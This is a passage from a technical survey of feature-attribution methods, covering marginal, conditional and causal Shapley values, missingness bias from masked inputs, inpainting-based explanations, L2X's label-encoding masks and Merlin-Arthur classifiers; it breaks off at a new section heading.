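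$$\mathbb E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

$Y$ is the program's output, and the right-hand side is marginal replacement. Conditioning on a high salary would instead select high earners, who also tend to be older, so part of the effect of age would count as an effect of salary.

Janzing and colleagues say that a 2016 paper by Datta, Sen and Zick already contains these ideas, at least implicitly. That paper's method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each hidden component separately, so it uses the product of marginals.

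The best-known illustration is very small. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be fair bits that are always equal, and let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. For the input (1, 1), the average outputs are:

| Kept | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

We can add the components in either order. Under conditional replacement, $X_2$ raises the average by 1/2 if we add it first and by 0 if we add it second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The same calculation gives 1/4 for $X_1$, so $X_1$, which the model uses, gets the same credit as $X_2$, which it ignores. Under marginal replacement, $X_1$ gets 1/2 and $X_2$ gets 0.

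This violates sensitivity, which requires that a component the model doesn't use gets zero credit. Shapley values guarantee zero credit only for a component that never changes the value function, and under conditional replacement $X_2$ changes the value function even though it can't change $f$.

This also happens when the components are correlated but not identical. If both are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the unused component gets a credit of $\rho x_2 / 2$. With a correlation of 0.1, the credit is a twentieth of the component's value.

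Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, but I don't think these add much to the argument. They used linear models and took the true contribution of component $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb E[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is its coefficient. Marginal Shapley values came closer to this than conditional ones, both on simulated data and on columns from a smartphone activity dataset. But for a linear model, this expression is the marginal Shapley value, because keeping component $j$ adds exactly that amount whatever else we keep. The experiments therefore measure how far apart the two kinds of value are, but don't show which is right.

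### The case for conditional replacement

Covert and colleagues start from what a model's output means. Developers usually train a classifier so that $f(x)$ estimates the probability of a class given the whole input. If we hide some components, they argue, the result should estimate the probability given the components that are left. Once we've fixed a distribution $q$ over inputs, the laws of probability determine what that estimate has to be:

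$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} q(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\; q(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S).$$

The first factor in the sum is the model's output, and the second is the conditional distribution of the hidden components. Covert and colleagues prove that only conditional replacement extends a model to subsets while satisfying these laws, and prove the same for models that predict a number.

In the example with two equal bits, suppose $f = x_1$ is the probability that a patient has a disease. Every patient with $X_2 = 1$ also has $X_1 = 1$, so the model gives each of them a probability of 1. Someone told only that $X_2 = 1$ should therefore also predict 1. Marginal replacement gives 1/2, which can't be the average for a group in which everyone's probability is 1.

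Some other replacements obey the laws of probability, but for a made-up population. The product of marginals, which is Datta and colleagues' version, describes a population in which all components are independent, and a fixed baseline describes one in which every input is the same. Marginal replacement, which Janzing and colleagues recommend, generally doesn't fit any single population. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ always match, for example, it draws matching values when both are hidden, but once we keep one, it draws the other independently.

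I think Janzing and colleagues could reply that they meant the number as the average effect of setting some fields, not as a probability given partial knowledge, so the formula above doesn't apply to it.

Conditional replacement also gives the scores a meaning in information theory. Assume that the model outputs the true probabilities. Then the gain in the log probability of the correct class $y$ from keeping $S$ is

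$$\log_2 p(y \mid x_S) - \log_2 p(y),$$

which is the pointwise mutual information, or how many bits $x_S$ provides about $y$. If the disease is present exactly when $X_1 = 1$, learning that $X_2 = 1$ raises the probability from 1/2 to 1, a gain of one bit. That's correct, since $X_2$ does tell you everything about the disease. Marginal replacement gives zero bits. Covert and colleagues admit that real models rarely output the true probabilities, so in practice the scores only approximate these quantities. If we measure instead how much the kept components tell us about the model's own output, we no longer need that assumption, though we still need conditional replacement.

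Aas, Jullum and Løland, as well as Frye and colleagues, have also objected on more practical grounds that marginal replacement evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. Nothing in training determines what a model should output for a child who drives, so an explanation that depends on this output partly describes behaviour irrelevant to real cases.

### Models that agree on every real row

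The disagreement becomes clearer if we compare three models on the two equal bits. For every row that can occur, they give the same output:

| Model | Marginal credit for $X_1$, $X_2$ | Conditional credit for $X_1$, $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The models give the same outputs on real rows, so their attributions can differ only if the replacement method runs them on impossible inputs. Marginal replacement does this, while conditional replacement uses only real rows and therefore gives the models identical attributions.

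The choice depends on whether the two components will ever differ. If a sensor for $X_2$ might fail, or an applicant might change one answer to get a loan, the three models will behave differently, and you can see how from the marginal credits. If the components will always be equal, the difference between the models doesn't matter.

Covert and colleagues concede that conditional replacement can make a component look important when the model doesn't use it, and say that other replacements may be preferable for people who want to know how the model computes its predictions. But they see it as useful for finding hidden influences, such as bias from sensitive attributes. Suppose $X_2$ is a person's sex and $X_1$ is a harmless-looking column that mirrors it. For the model $x_1$, marginal replacement gives sex no credit, which is correct for the formula but doesn't show that the model's predictions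 differ between men and women. Conditional replacement gives sex a credit of 1/4. But sex would get the same 1/4 if the model used the sex column directly, and an auditor may well need to know which is happening.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither marginal nor conditional replacement is right in general, and proposes choosing between them based on the explanation's purpose. Marginal replacement is for explanations that should be true to the model, and conditional replacement is for those that should be true to the data. The paper bases its argument on two applications, one of which uses NHANES, a US health survey.

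### Estimating the conditional distribution for a table

Conditional replacement is hard to carry out because each of the $2^d$ possible kept subsets has its own conditional distribution, and the true distributions are unknown.

If we fill the hidden components using only the rows that match the kept values, we quickly run out of data. With 10,000 rows and independent, evenly split yes-or-no columns, about ten rows match when we keep ten values, and the expected number falls to 0.01 when we keep twenty. If a column is continuous, there may be no exact match even for one value.

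Aas and colleagues proposed several alternatives. The simplest is to assume that the whole table follows a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The hidden components are then also normal, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S).$$

If two columns have a correlation of 0.8 and the kept value is two standard deviations above its average, conditional replacement draws the hidden value from a distribution centred 1.6 standard deviations above its own average, with a spread of 0.6 standard deviations. Marginal replacement would centre the distribution on the average, with a spread of 1 standard deviation.

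A Gaussian copula reshapes each column to look normal, applies the same formula, then reverses the reshaping. This preserves the shape of each column, so a column of incomes never gets negative values. A kernel estimator makes no assumption about shape. It weights every row by $\exp(-\mathrm{dist}^2/2\sigma^2)$, where dist is the row's distance from the kept values in standard deviations, scaled for the number of kept columns.

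A curved relationship shows how much these assumptions matter. Let $X_1$ be standard normal and let $X_2 = X_1^2$. If we keep $X_1 = 2$, the hidden value has to be 4. With unlimited data, the estimators would draw the following:

| Estimator | Mean of the draws for $X_2$ | Standard deviation | Negative draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| true conditional distribution | 4 | 0 | none |
| multivariate normal | 1 | 1.4 | 24% |
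| Gaussian copula | 1 | 1.4 | none |
| kernel, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ | 3.4 | 1.1 | none |
| marginal replacement | 1 | 1.4 | none |

The correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is zero, because large positive and large negative values of $X_1$ give the same square. The normal estimator therefore misses the relationship completely, and so does the copula, which in effect draws from the marginal distribution. The kernel does much better. But when the data are normal, the normal estimator is exact and the kernel is slightly off.

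The kernel gets worse as we keep more columns. SHAPR, the software for Aas and colleagues' method, uses $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ by default. With this value and normal data, we can calculate that the weighted average of the rows lies only a fraction $10/(10 + |S|)$ of the way from the average row to the kept values. That fraction is 91% for one kept column, 50% for ten and 17% for fifty, by which point the draws are nearly marginal. Using only the closest rows helps, but leaves fewer to average. The models in Janzing and colleagues' kernel experiment had only three inputs, so the estimator conditioned on at most two whenever any input was hidden.

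For models made of decision trees, one version of the TreeSHAP algorithm follows both branches wherever a tree splits on a hidden component, then averages the results in proportion to how many data rows took each branch. This is fast, but only a rough approximation, and Covert and colleagues find that it isn't consistent with any distribution. For the model $f = x_1$, the tree splits only on $X_1$. If we hide $X_1$ and keep $X_2 = 1$, the algorithm averages both branches and returns 1/2, as marginal replacement does, instead of the conditional answer of 1.

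Neural networks can handle all the subsets at once. One option is a generative model that fills in whatever is missing, as Frye and colleagues used. Another is a surrogate, a second network that sees only the kept components and is trained to predict the original model's output, with a new random subset each time. If training penalises squared error, the surrogate's best possible prediction is the conditional average, which is the average output over all inputs that share the kept values. The subsets must be chosen independently of the input, because otherwise the choice of what to hide reveals information about it. Covert and colleagues note that L2X, a surrogate method, breaks this rule.

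Training a separate model for every subset is expected to give the best approximation, because each model has a fairly simple task, but 20 columns would already require about a million models. A single surrogate model for all subsets takes far less computation, but its own errors end up in the explanation, where they look just like properties of the original model.

### Drawing from a causal graph

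The word "intervention" causes a lot of confusion because researchers use it in two senses. Janzing and colleagues intervene on the program's input fields, whereas Parafita and colleagues, who work on a causal variant, intervene on the world, so that giving someone a degree can also make them senior. Papers use "interventional Shapley values" for both.

When we intervene on the world, a feature's credit depends on the direction of causation. Take the model $f = x_1$ with equal bits again. If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, then setting $X_2$ to 1 also sets $X_1$ to 1, and $X_2$ gets a credit of 1/4, as under conditional replacement. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, or something else causes both, then setting $X_2$ does not change $X_1$, and $X_2$ gets a credit of 0, as under marginal replacement.

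*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) compares causal values with marginal and conditional ones for linear models with two components. If the components have a common cause, the causal values equal the marginal ones, and if each influences the other, they equal the conditional ones. If one component causes the other, the causal values can differ from both. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, marginal and conditional replacement both give each component a credit of 1/4. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, the causal credits are 3/8 for $X_1$ and 1/8 for $X_2$, because the cause gets part of the credit for its effect.

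The causal approach requires knowing the causal graph. Until recently, it also took a lot of manual work. Jung and colleagues' do-SHAP, which defines the value of a subset as $\mathbb E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)]$, required a separate statistical formula for each subset, and often separate models to estimate its terms. Parafita and colleagues instead train one structural causal model, which learns how each variable depends on its direct causes. To evaluate a subset, they fix the kept variables and generate the others in causal order. Their method still requires the graph, and the data must be enough to determine the causal effects given that graph.

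In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to learn the graph from data. Their method uses the PC algorithm, which starts by connecting every pair of variables, removes the connections that statistical tests show to be unnecessary, and then orients as many of the remaining ones as it can. The method draws each hidden component that has no causes in the graph from its marginal distribution, and each of the others from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of its causes.

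I see two problems with this. Observational tests of this kind can't orient a connection between just two variables, since $X_1 \to X_2$ and $X_2 \to X_1$ fit the data equally well, and the example above shows that the credit can depend on the direction. The second problem is more serious if the goal is to find out what a model relies on. Ng and colleagues multiply each component's credit by its estimated causal effect on the real outcome, so a component with no causal path to the outcome gets zero. If a classifier recognises polar bears by the snow, for example, the snow would get no credit.

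### Has the dispute narrowed?

The theoretical disagreement has narrowed a good deal. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, writes that none of the three main distributions is better than the others and that each is "the right answer to a different question". He recommends marginal replacement for auditing what a model has learned, even if it produces impossible inputs such as teenage grandmothers. He recommends conditional replacement when such inputs would be misleading and the causal relationships are unknown, and a causal graph for planning real interventions.

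Watson also shows that the choice matters much more for some datasets than for others. One of his models imitates COMPAS, a risk score that US judges use in bail decisions. For the 264 defendants with the highest predicted risk, all three distributions gave similar results, though race got more credit with a causal graph than under marginal replacement, because the graph lets race influence the other columns. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Watson computed the conditional values with TreeSHAP, which can behave like marginal replacement. In a model of diabetes progression in 442 patients, total cholesterol, which is strongly correlated with the other cholesterol measurements, got fairly large credit under marginal replacement and almost none under the other two distributions.

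More recent work mostly takes the same view. Sarpong and Commey treat marginal and conditional replacement as different specifications and ask researchers to report which they used. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, instead ask what it means for a component to be irrelevant. It might mean that the function never changes with the component, that the component adds no information about the outcome once we know the others, or that intervening on it has no effect. They prove that the first two coincide if the outcome is an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the components and no component is redundant. The equal bits fail the last condition. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, each bit is irrelevant in the second sense, because the other already determines the output, but not in the first, because the function uses both.

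A causally irrelevant component gets a causal Shapley value of zero, but Raskutti and colleagues also warn that a zero doesn't prove irrelevance, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

The agreement isn't complete. Parafita et al. and Ng et al. still present their causal versions as corrections to SHAP, which makes sense if you want to know about the world but not if you want to know which columns a program reads. "True to the data" has also started to take on other meanings. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) use the phrase for a neural network that estimates Shapley values from a table of inputs and predictions, without access to the model. Since many models could have produced the same predictions, its target is the average explanation over the models that seem plausible given its training. This can agree with conditional replacement. For example, if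 $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equally plausible models for the two equal bits, averaging their marginal credits gives 1/4 each. But if most models in the training data used $x_1$, the average would shift towards $X_1$, while the conditional credits would stay the same.

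## Generating realistic replacements, and what happens without them

Conditional replacement is already difficult for a table with twenty columns. A photograph can contain 150,528 numbers, so most methods use noise, blur or a flat colour instead. An image that is half photograph and half noise is an off-distribution input. Kolek and colleagues warn that such inputs may lie in "undeveloped regions" of the model, so the distortion measured there, whether high or low, may be poor evidence of how the network treats real photographs. Explanations based on that distortion can therefore be misleading.

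### How far the predictions drift

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels and compared two networks of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and needs a value at every pixel, so they blacked out the removed patches. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which treats a picture as a set of patches labelled with their positions, so they could leave the removed patches out of the input.

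On intact photographs, ResNet's predictions were spread fairly evenly across the classes. With a random half of each picture blacked out, they were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Black squares make a photograph look somewhat like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the mask. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, ResNet's predictions had little to do with the subject. They also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, so lost evidence probably doesn't explain the changes. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction, and when it switched, the new class was usually related to the old one.

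The bias seriously affected LIME, which explains an image by hiding random groups of patches. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight colours for the missing patches. For ResNet, the top-ranked patches under two colours overlapped barely more than two random selections would. Removing LIME's highest-ranked patches changed ResNet's predictions about as fast as removing random ones. But for the transformer, LIME's ranking was clearly better than a random one.

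In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) found much the same skew with grey. LIME generated 100,000 partly greyed-out pictures from 200 photographs, and a ResNet-50 assigned 20.5% of them to three classes, jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom), compared with the 0.3% expected if predictions were spread evenly. In one photograph, covering part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.39. Greying out scattered parts of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there.

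To put a number on the skew, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs ($p_c$) and on inputs with missing components ($q_c$):

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a model labels half of the intact scans "healthy" but 90% of the damaged ones, the bias is 0.37. A bias of zero means only that the model predicts each class as often on damaged inputs as on intact ones. With two equally common classes, a model that reversed every prediction on damaged inputs would also score zero. Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias in medical images, tables and exam questions, and found that it depends strongly on the share of components missing. In brain scans it persisted even when they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be.

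### Filling the gap with an inpainter

The most direct remedy is a better filling. An inpainter $G$ takes the visible part of the input, the mask $s$ and a random seed $n$, and returns values for the hidden part. Heiß and colleagues put it into the rate-distortion method, where the obfuscated input becomes

$$y = x \odot s + G(x \odot s,\, s,\, n) \odot (1 - s).$$

The distortion and the penalty on the size of the mask do not change. If $G$ were perfect, each new seed would give a fresh draw from the conditional distribution given the kept values.

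Heiß and colleagues trained their inpainter as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network fills random gaps in real examples, a second learns to distinguish the results from intact examples, and the first is trained to fool the second. Their inpainter for instrument recordings hadn't fully converged after 200 passes through the data, but they judged its output satisfactory. Training an inpainter requires data like the data used to train the classifier, which may be unavailable if the classifier came inside a larger software package.

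The idea goes back to Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. Their method, FIDO, learns a probability of being kept for every pixel:

1. Start every probability at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of binary masks from the current probabilities.
3. Fill the hidden pixels of each masked picture with the inpainter.
4. Run the classifier, and compute a loss that falls as the log-odds of the class rise and goes up by $\lambda$ for every pixel kept.
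5. Adjust the probabilities to lower the loss, then return to step 2.

After 300 batches, the probabilities are the explanation. One picture took about a minute on a single graphics processor.

The masks have to be binary because an inpainter fills in the pixels marked as missing, and a soft mask value such as 0.4 doesn't specify whether a pixel is missing. Chang and colleagues also tried an inpainter with Fong and Vedaldi's soft masks, treating every pixel below a threshold as hidden. Depending on the threshold, the maps were too spread out or too sparse.

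The evidence that inpainting improves explanations is mixed. One test crops the picture to the smallest box around the important pixels, enlarges it and classifies it again. Small boxes that preserve the class get lower scores, which are better. FIDO scored −0.02 with its strongest inpainter, against 0.73 to 0.84 with random colours, blur or the mean colour. But when Chang and colleagues compared the boxes with ones people had drawn around the objects, FIDO's boxes with the same inpainter missed 57% of the time. Boxes from the simple fillings missed 51% to 53% of the time, and a box in the middle of every picture missed only 47%. Chang and colleagues argue that human boxes are a poor target, because a classifier may need only part of an animal or may use something next to it. In a picture of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO highlighted the net around the fish.

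Agarwal and Nguyen measure accuracy by agreement with boxes drawn by people. When they added an inpainter to three existing methods, the share of missed boxes fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for a sliding patch, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME, and from 29.4% to 24.0% for Fong and Vedaldi's mask search. The inpainter accounted for only 0.4 points of the last drop, and the rest came from a simpler search procedure that Agarwal and Nguyen introduced at the same time.

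The evidence on irrelevant regions is more convincing. Sliding a grey patch over areas outside the object changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch. LIME's maps also varied less between random seeds with inpainting, although plain LIME was more stable for some pictures, mostly of birds and medium-sized objects.

They also tested how well each filling removes an object. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole, and counted how often a classifier still named the right species:

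| Filling | Still recognised |
|---|---|
| original bird | 92.3% |
| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| inpainter | 8.9% |
| noise | 4.4% |

Noise has the lowest figure, but the bird's outline is still visible in the noise, so the classifier may be failing because the picture is strange. Blur hides too little. Even with the whole picture blurred, the average confidence in the correct class across 2,000 photographs was 0.32, compared with 0.001 by chance.

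### Should the inpainter fill in the object or the background?

Chang and colleagues and Agarwal and Nguyen used the same inpainter but disagree about which part of the image it should fill in. A search for a sufficient subset keeps the object and has the inpainter generate the background. Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on 50 photographs of birds and found feathers and beaks in the new backgrounds. The inpainter had learned to fill a gap by continuing the rest of the scene, so when it was given only a bird, it generated more bird parts. Those parts are evidence for the class, so the kept subset can look more sufficient than it is. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore search for the smallest region to remove, which has the inpainter extend the background over the object.

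Chang and colleagues tried both searches and preferred the one that keeps the object, because the deletion maps contained more stray marks. A few odd pixels can lower the score for one class by raising the score of any of the other 999, but raising the score of one particular class is harder.

Both objections seem right. The first is about a weak inpainter and the second is about a classifier that odd pixels can easily mislead, so better inpainters should make it safer to keep the object. The rate-distortion method can't replace the object instead, because it defines relevance by what must be kept.

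### What realistic fillings cost

An inpainter may restore what the mask was hiding. When Agarwal and Nguyen covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, and the classifier's score fell less than it had with grey. Conditional replacement should behave this way, since the rest of the car makes the missing part predictable. But the smaller drop does not show whether the classifier was using that part.

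The inpainter's biases also affect the explanation. In the dataset where polar bears are the only animals photographed in snow, if we hide the bear and keep the snow, an inpainter trained on those photographs will probably put a polar bear back. The score for "polar bear" then stays high whether the classifier detects bears or snow, so we can't tell which it detects. A grey patch might have let us tell. The risk is greatest when the inpainter and the classifier are trained on the same data, as they were in Agarwal and Nguyen's work.

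Replacements can also lack variety. The inpainter in both sets of image experiments takes a picture and a mask but no seed, so it returns only one filling per mask. Each filling therefore serves as a baseline that changes with the kept subset. In the salary example, three quarters of the employees with a degree are over 40 and senior. If an inpainter always filled in this most common case, the average output with the degree kept would be 1 instead of 3/4, and the variance would be zero.

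The inpainter also took time to run, about 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics processor. At that speed, LIME's default of 1,000 samples takes over three minutes, and a patch that slides through 4,356 positions takes almost 15 minutes.

Diffusion models had largely replaced GANs for generating images by 2024, and they can also inpaint. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. One common way to inpaint is to put the visible pixels back after every step, so that the filling gradually comes to fit them. Different seeds give different fillings, as the formula for $y$ requires, although this procedure only approximates the conditional distribution. It is also slow, since at 50 steps per filling, LIME's 1,000 samples would need 50,000 passes through the generator. A better generator would not help with the polar bear problem, because a perfect model of that dataset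 would always put a bear in the snow.

*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) keeps FIDO's random masks but replaces the inpainter, on the grounds that generative filling over-regularises the result. Knockoffs are artificial copies of the input's components, built so that swapping any fixed set of originals for their copies doesn't change the distribution of inputs. Mixtures of originals and copies are therefore as realistic as the data. An exact duplicate of the input also has this property but hides nothing, so useful knockoffs must differ from the originals.

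### Training a model to expect gaps

Another approach is to train the model on incomplete inputs rather than make the inputs more realistic. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the image patches blacked out at random. The retrained network's predictions flipped much less when patches were removed, and LIME's ranking of patches now beat a random one. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs. Explanations of the retrained network may not apply to the original, but this doesn't matter if you plan to use the retrained one.

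Retraining also works better for some models than for others. The shift from 50% to 90% "healthy" corresponds to a bias of 0.37. Sridhar and colleagues' retrained image model had a bias of only 0.0007 for brain scans, while Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, still had biases of 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions after the same retraining.

Leaving patches out of a transformer's input avoids retraining. But the transformer was not trained on incomplete pictures, so these inputs are off-distribution too. The method relies on the network handling them well, which needs checking for each model. XGBoost, a popular program for tabular data, has built-in support for missing values, but this support made the bias worse on two of Sridhar and colleagues' datasets.

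Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes much less computation than retraining. It leaves the model unchanged and passes its logits $z$ through a linear map, $Wz + b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output for a damaged input matches the model's prediction for the intact one. For a model with two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. The correction works better with a separate map for each fraction of missing components, and it often did as well as retraining or better.

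The MCal paper concludes that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the output. This is plausible for the cases where MCal works. MCal can undo a general drift towards "healthy", but its correction depends only on the logits. If two damaged scans produce the same logits, they get the same corrected output, even if a tumour is visible in only one of them.

A surrogate trained to predict from incomplete inputs also leaves the original model unchanged, and it needs no replacement values for the missing components. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, train one called EVAL-X by hiding each component with probability 1/2. A surrogate trained on the true labels describes the data, while one trained on the original model's outputs describes how that model behaves on real inputs.

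### Ruling out impossible combinations

In a table, some unrealistic inputs are easy to exclude because they break a known rule. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives the example of loan applications with columns for age and life stage. Every age belongs to one life stage, and 35 is always "middle", but marginal replacement can keep an age of 35 and draw the life stage "older" from another applicant.

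RelShap collects such rules from the database design, the query that produced the table and the data, and the user then checks them. When RelShap keeps a subset, it also keeps every component that the subset determines, so keeping age means keeping life stage. By default, it draws the rest from another row, as in marginal replacement, but accepts only combinations that satisfy the rules.

This changed the explanation for a 35-year-old whose application had been rejected. KernelSHAP gave life stage the most credit, +0.23. With the rule in force, life stage got zero credit and age got the most. Lee and colleagues also built a test where the correct answer was known, because the prediction for every possible applicant depended only on age. KernelSHAP broke the rule in 31.8% of the subsets it evaluated. Sampling from an estimated conditional distribution broke it in 4.8%, and ManifoldShap, which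 restricts the draws to a learned approximation of where the data lie, broke it in 5.1%. RelShap never broke it and was the only one of the four methods that ranked age above life stage for every applicant.

A test built around a strict rule favours a method that enforces strict rules. RelShap's rules exclude only impossible combinations, so it can still draw a very unlikely combination of age and spending. Impossible combinations are common in standard methods, though. On the datasets where Lee and colleagues used only rules about one column determining another, 64% to 74% of the subsets in these methods broke at least one rule, depending on how the method chose its subsets. Finding the rules took under 12 seconds for seven of the nine datasets and about eight minutes for the slowest.

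The main danger is a rule that holds only by accident. If no value repeats in a column of exact incomes, income "determines" every other column. The loan example has a similar problem when RelShap uses an optional mode that traces each row back to its source records. Only one applicant is 35, so keeping the age also fixes that applicant's employment and spending, and age alone restores the whole row and the original prediction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that false rules found in small datasets would carry over into the explanations.

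### When the mask encodes the class

Even with good replacement values, the mask can give the classifier information, as when the outline of a greyed-out bird shows that it is a bird. The problem is much worse when one network selects which components to keep and another learns to predict the class from that selection, as in L2X.

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and allowed it to keep one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, although one pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. The selector had access to the whole image, so it could identify the digit and choose a pixel position to represent it, and the predictor learned the code. The 784 positions were more than enough to encode ten digits. Jethani and colleagues prove that such training favors this kind of encoding. If the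 input determines the class and has at least as many components as there are classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of components kept retains at most one.

A code can also hide a component that determines which other components matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, the relevant evidence is a heart scan, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can keep only the scan or only the X-ray, and the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one it receives, so troponin never appears in the explanation. In three simulated datasets with such a component, L2X selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

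EVAL-X can't learn such a code, because its training masks don't depend on the image. Given the pixels that L2X had selected, it classified only 11.4% of the digits correctly, close to chance. Jethani and colleagues then trained a selector, REAL-X, with a predictor of this kind. EVAL-X classified 86.7% of the digits correctly from REAL-X's selections, and in the simulated datasets REAL-X always selected the directing component. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations for 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

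The 11.4% may understate what one pixel reveals, because EVAL-X wasn't trained on anything like a mask with one visible pixel. If each of 784 pixels is visible with probability 1/2, a training mask shows about 392 on average and almost never fewer than 300. Choosing the number of visible pixels at random first, then the pixels, would fix this. It wouldn't vindicate L2X, since no evaluator could reach 96% from one pixel unless the choice of pixel encoded the label.

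A classifier that is already fixed can't learn a code, but a search over masks can still find shapes that the classifier happens to respond to, like the marks in the sky that Fong and Vedaldi's search produced.

### Guarantees without a model of the data

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, object to inpainters for the more basic reason that no method bounds how far a generative model is from the true conditional distribution. They avoid needing a generative model by training a classifier, Arthur, that takes part of an input directly. One of two selectors chooses the part. Merlin is designed to make Arthur's output correct and Morgana to make it wrong. Arthur isn't told which selector chose the part, and may answer "don't know".

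Morgana's role is to make codes useless. Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in photographs of boats and of islands. Merlin and Arthur could agree that sea means "boat" and sky means "island", and they would classify every photograph correctly. But Morgana can select the sky in a photograph of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to select the boat itself.

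On test data, completeness is how often Arthur is right with Merlin's selections, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to make him give a wrong class. Suppose the best possible Arthur, facing the strongest possible Morgana, fails in at least one of these ways on a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, with those inputs excluded, every part Merlin selects occurs in only one class.

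To prove this, suppose Merlin selects a part $z$ from a boat photograph, $z$ also occurs in an island photograph, and neither photograph has been set aside. Arthur must answer "boat" to $z$, since otherwise the boat photograph would count as a failure. But Morgana could select $z$ from the island photograph, and Arthur would again answer "boat". The island photograph would then count as a failure, which contradicts the assumption that neither photograph was set aside.

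Setting aside even a few inputs can change how informative a feature is. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset with seven pictures in each class. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six fruits. In the second, six pictures show one fruit each, and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin can select a fish to mean the first class and a fruit to mean the second. This fails on only two of the 14 pictures, so $\epsilon$ is 1/7. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so selecting a single fish gives no information about the class in the full dataset.

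They call this asymmetric feature correlation, meaning that the same parts are spread over many inputs in one class and concentrated in a few in the other. In the example it equals 6. A second theorem covers the full dataset and allows all three players to be imperfect, but its guarantee depends on this correlation, which is hard to calculate for real data. The correlation can't exceed the number of parts Merlin could select from one input, but that number is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ for ten freely chosen pixels of an MNIST image.

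Precision is the chance that another input containing the selected part has the same class. If there are two equally common classes, an average precision of 95% guarantees that the selected parts carry, on average, at least 0.71 bits of information about the class, out of the one bit needed to identify it.

Wäldchen and colleagues rely on other assumptions instead of a model of the data. Each input must belong to exactly one of two classes, and the test data must be representative. Morgana must also be strong enough compared with Merlin, because a weak Morgana makes Arthur look sounder than it is. They evaluated the approach on two small datasets, where they could check the information directly, and tested the bounds on one of them, MNIST. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same game to concepts extracted from an input instead of pixels, and limits Merlin and Morgana to a few concepts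 each.

The approach also requires training a new classifier for the game. It cannot explain a network that is already in use unless Arthur learns to predict that network's outputs, which makes Arthur a surrogate.

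## Why the smallest sufficient subset is hard to find

For a network already in use, the obvious way to find the smallest sufficient subset is to score every subset and take the smallest one that passes. There are two separate obstacles to this.

The smallest sufficient subset is hard to find for two reasons. First, there are too many subsets to check them all, about $10^{236}$ for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels. Second, scoring even one subset exactly takes too much computation. If every pixel is black or white and we keep ten of them, the probability that the prediction stays the same is an average over $2^{774}$ ways to fill in the rest.

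Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, gives good reasons to think that no algorithm can find the smallest sufficient subset for every classifier without brute force, though algorithms do avoid brute force for many other problems.

### A search on top of a count

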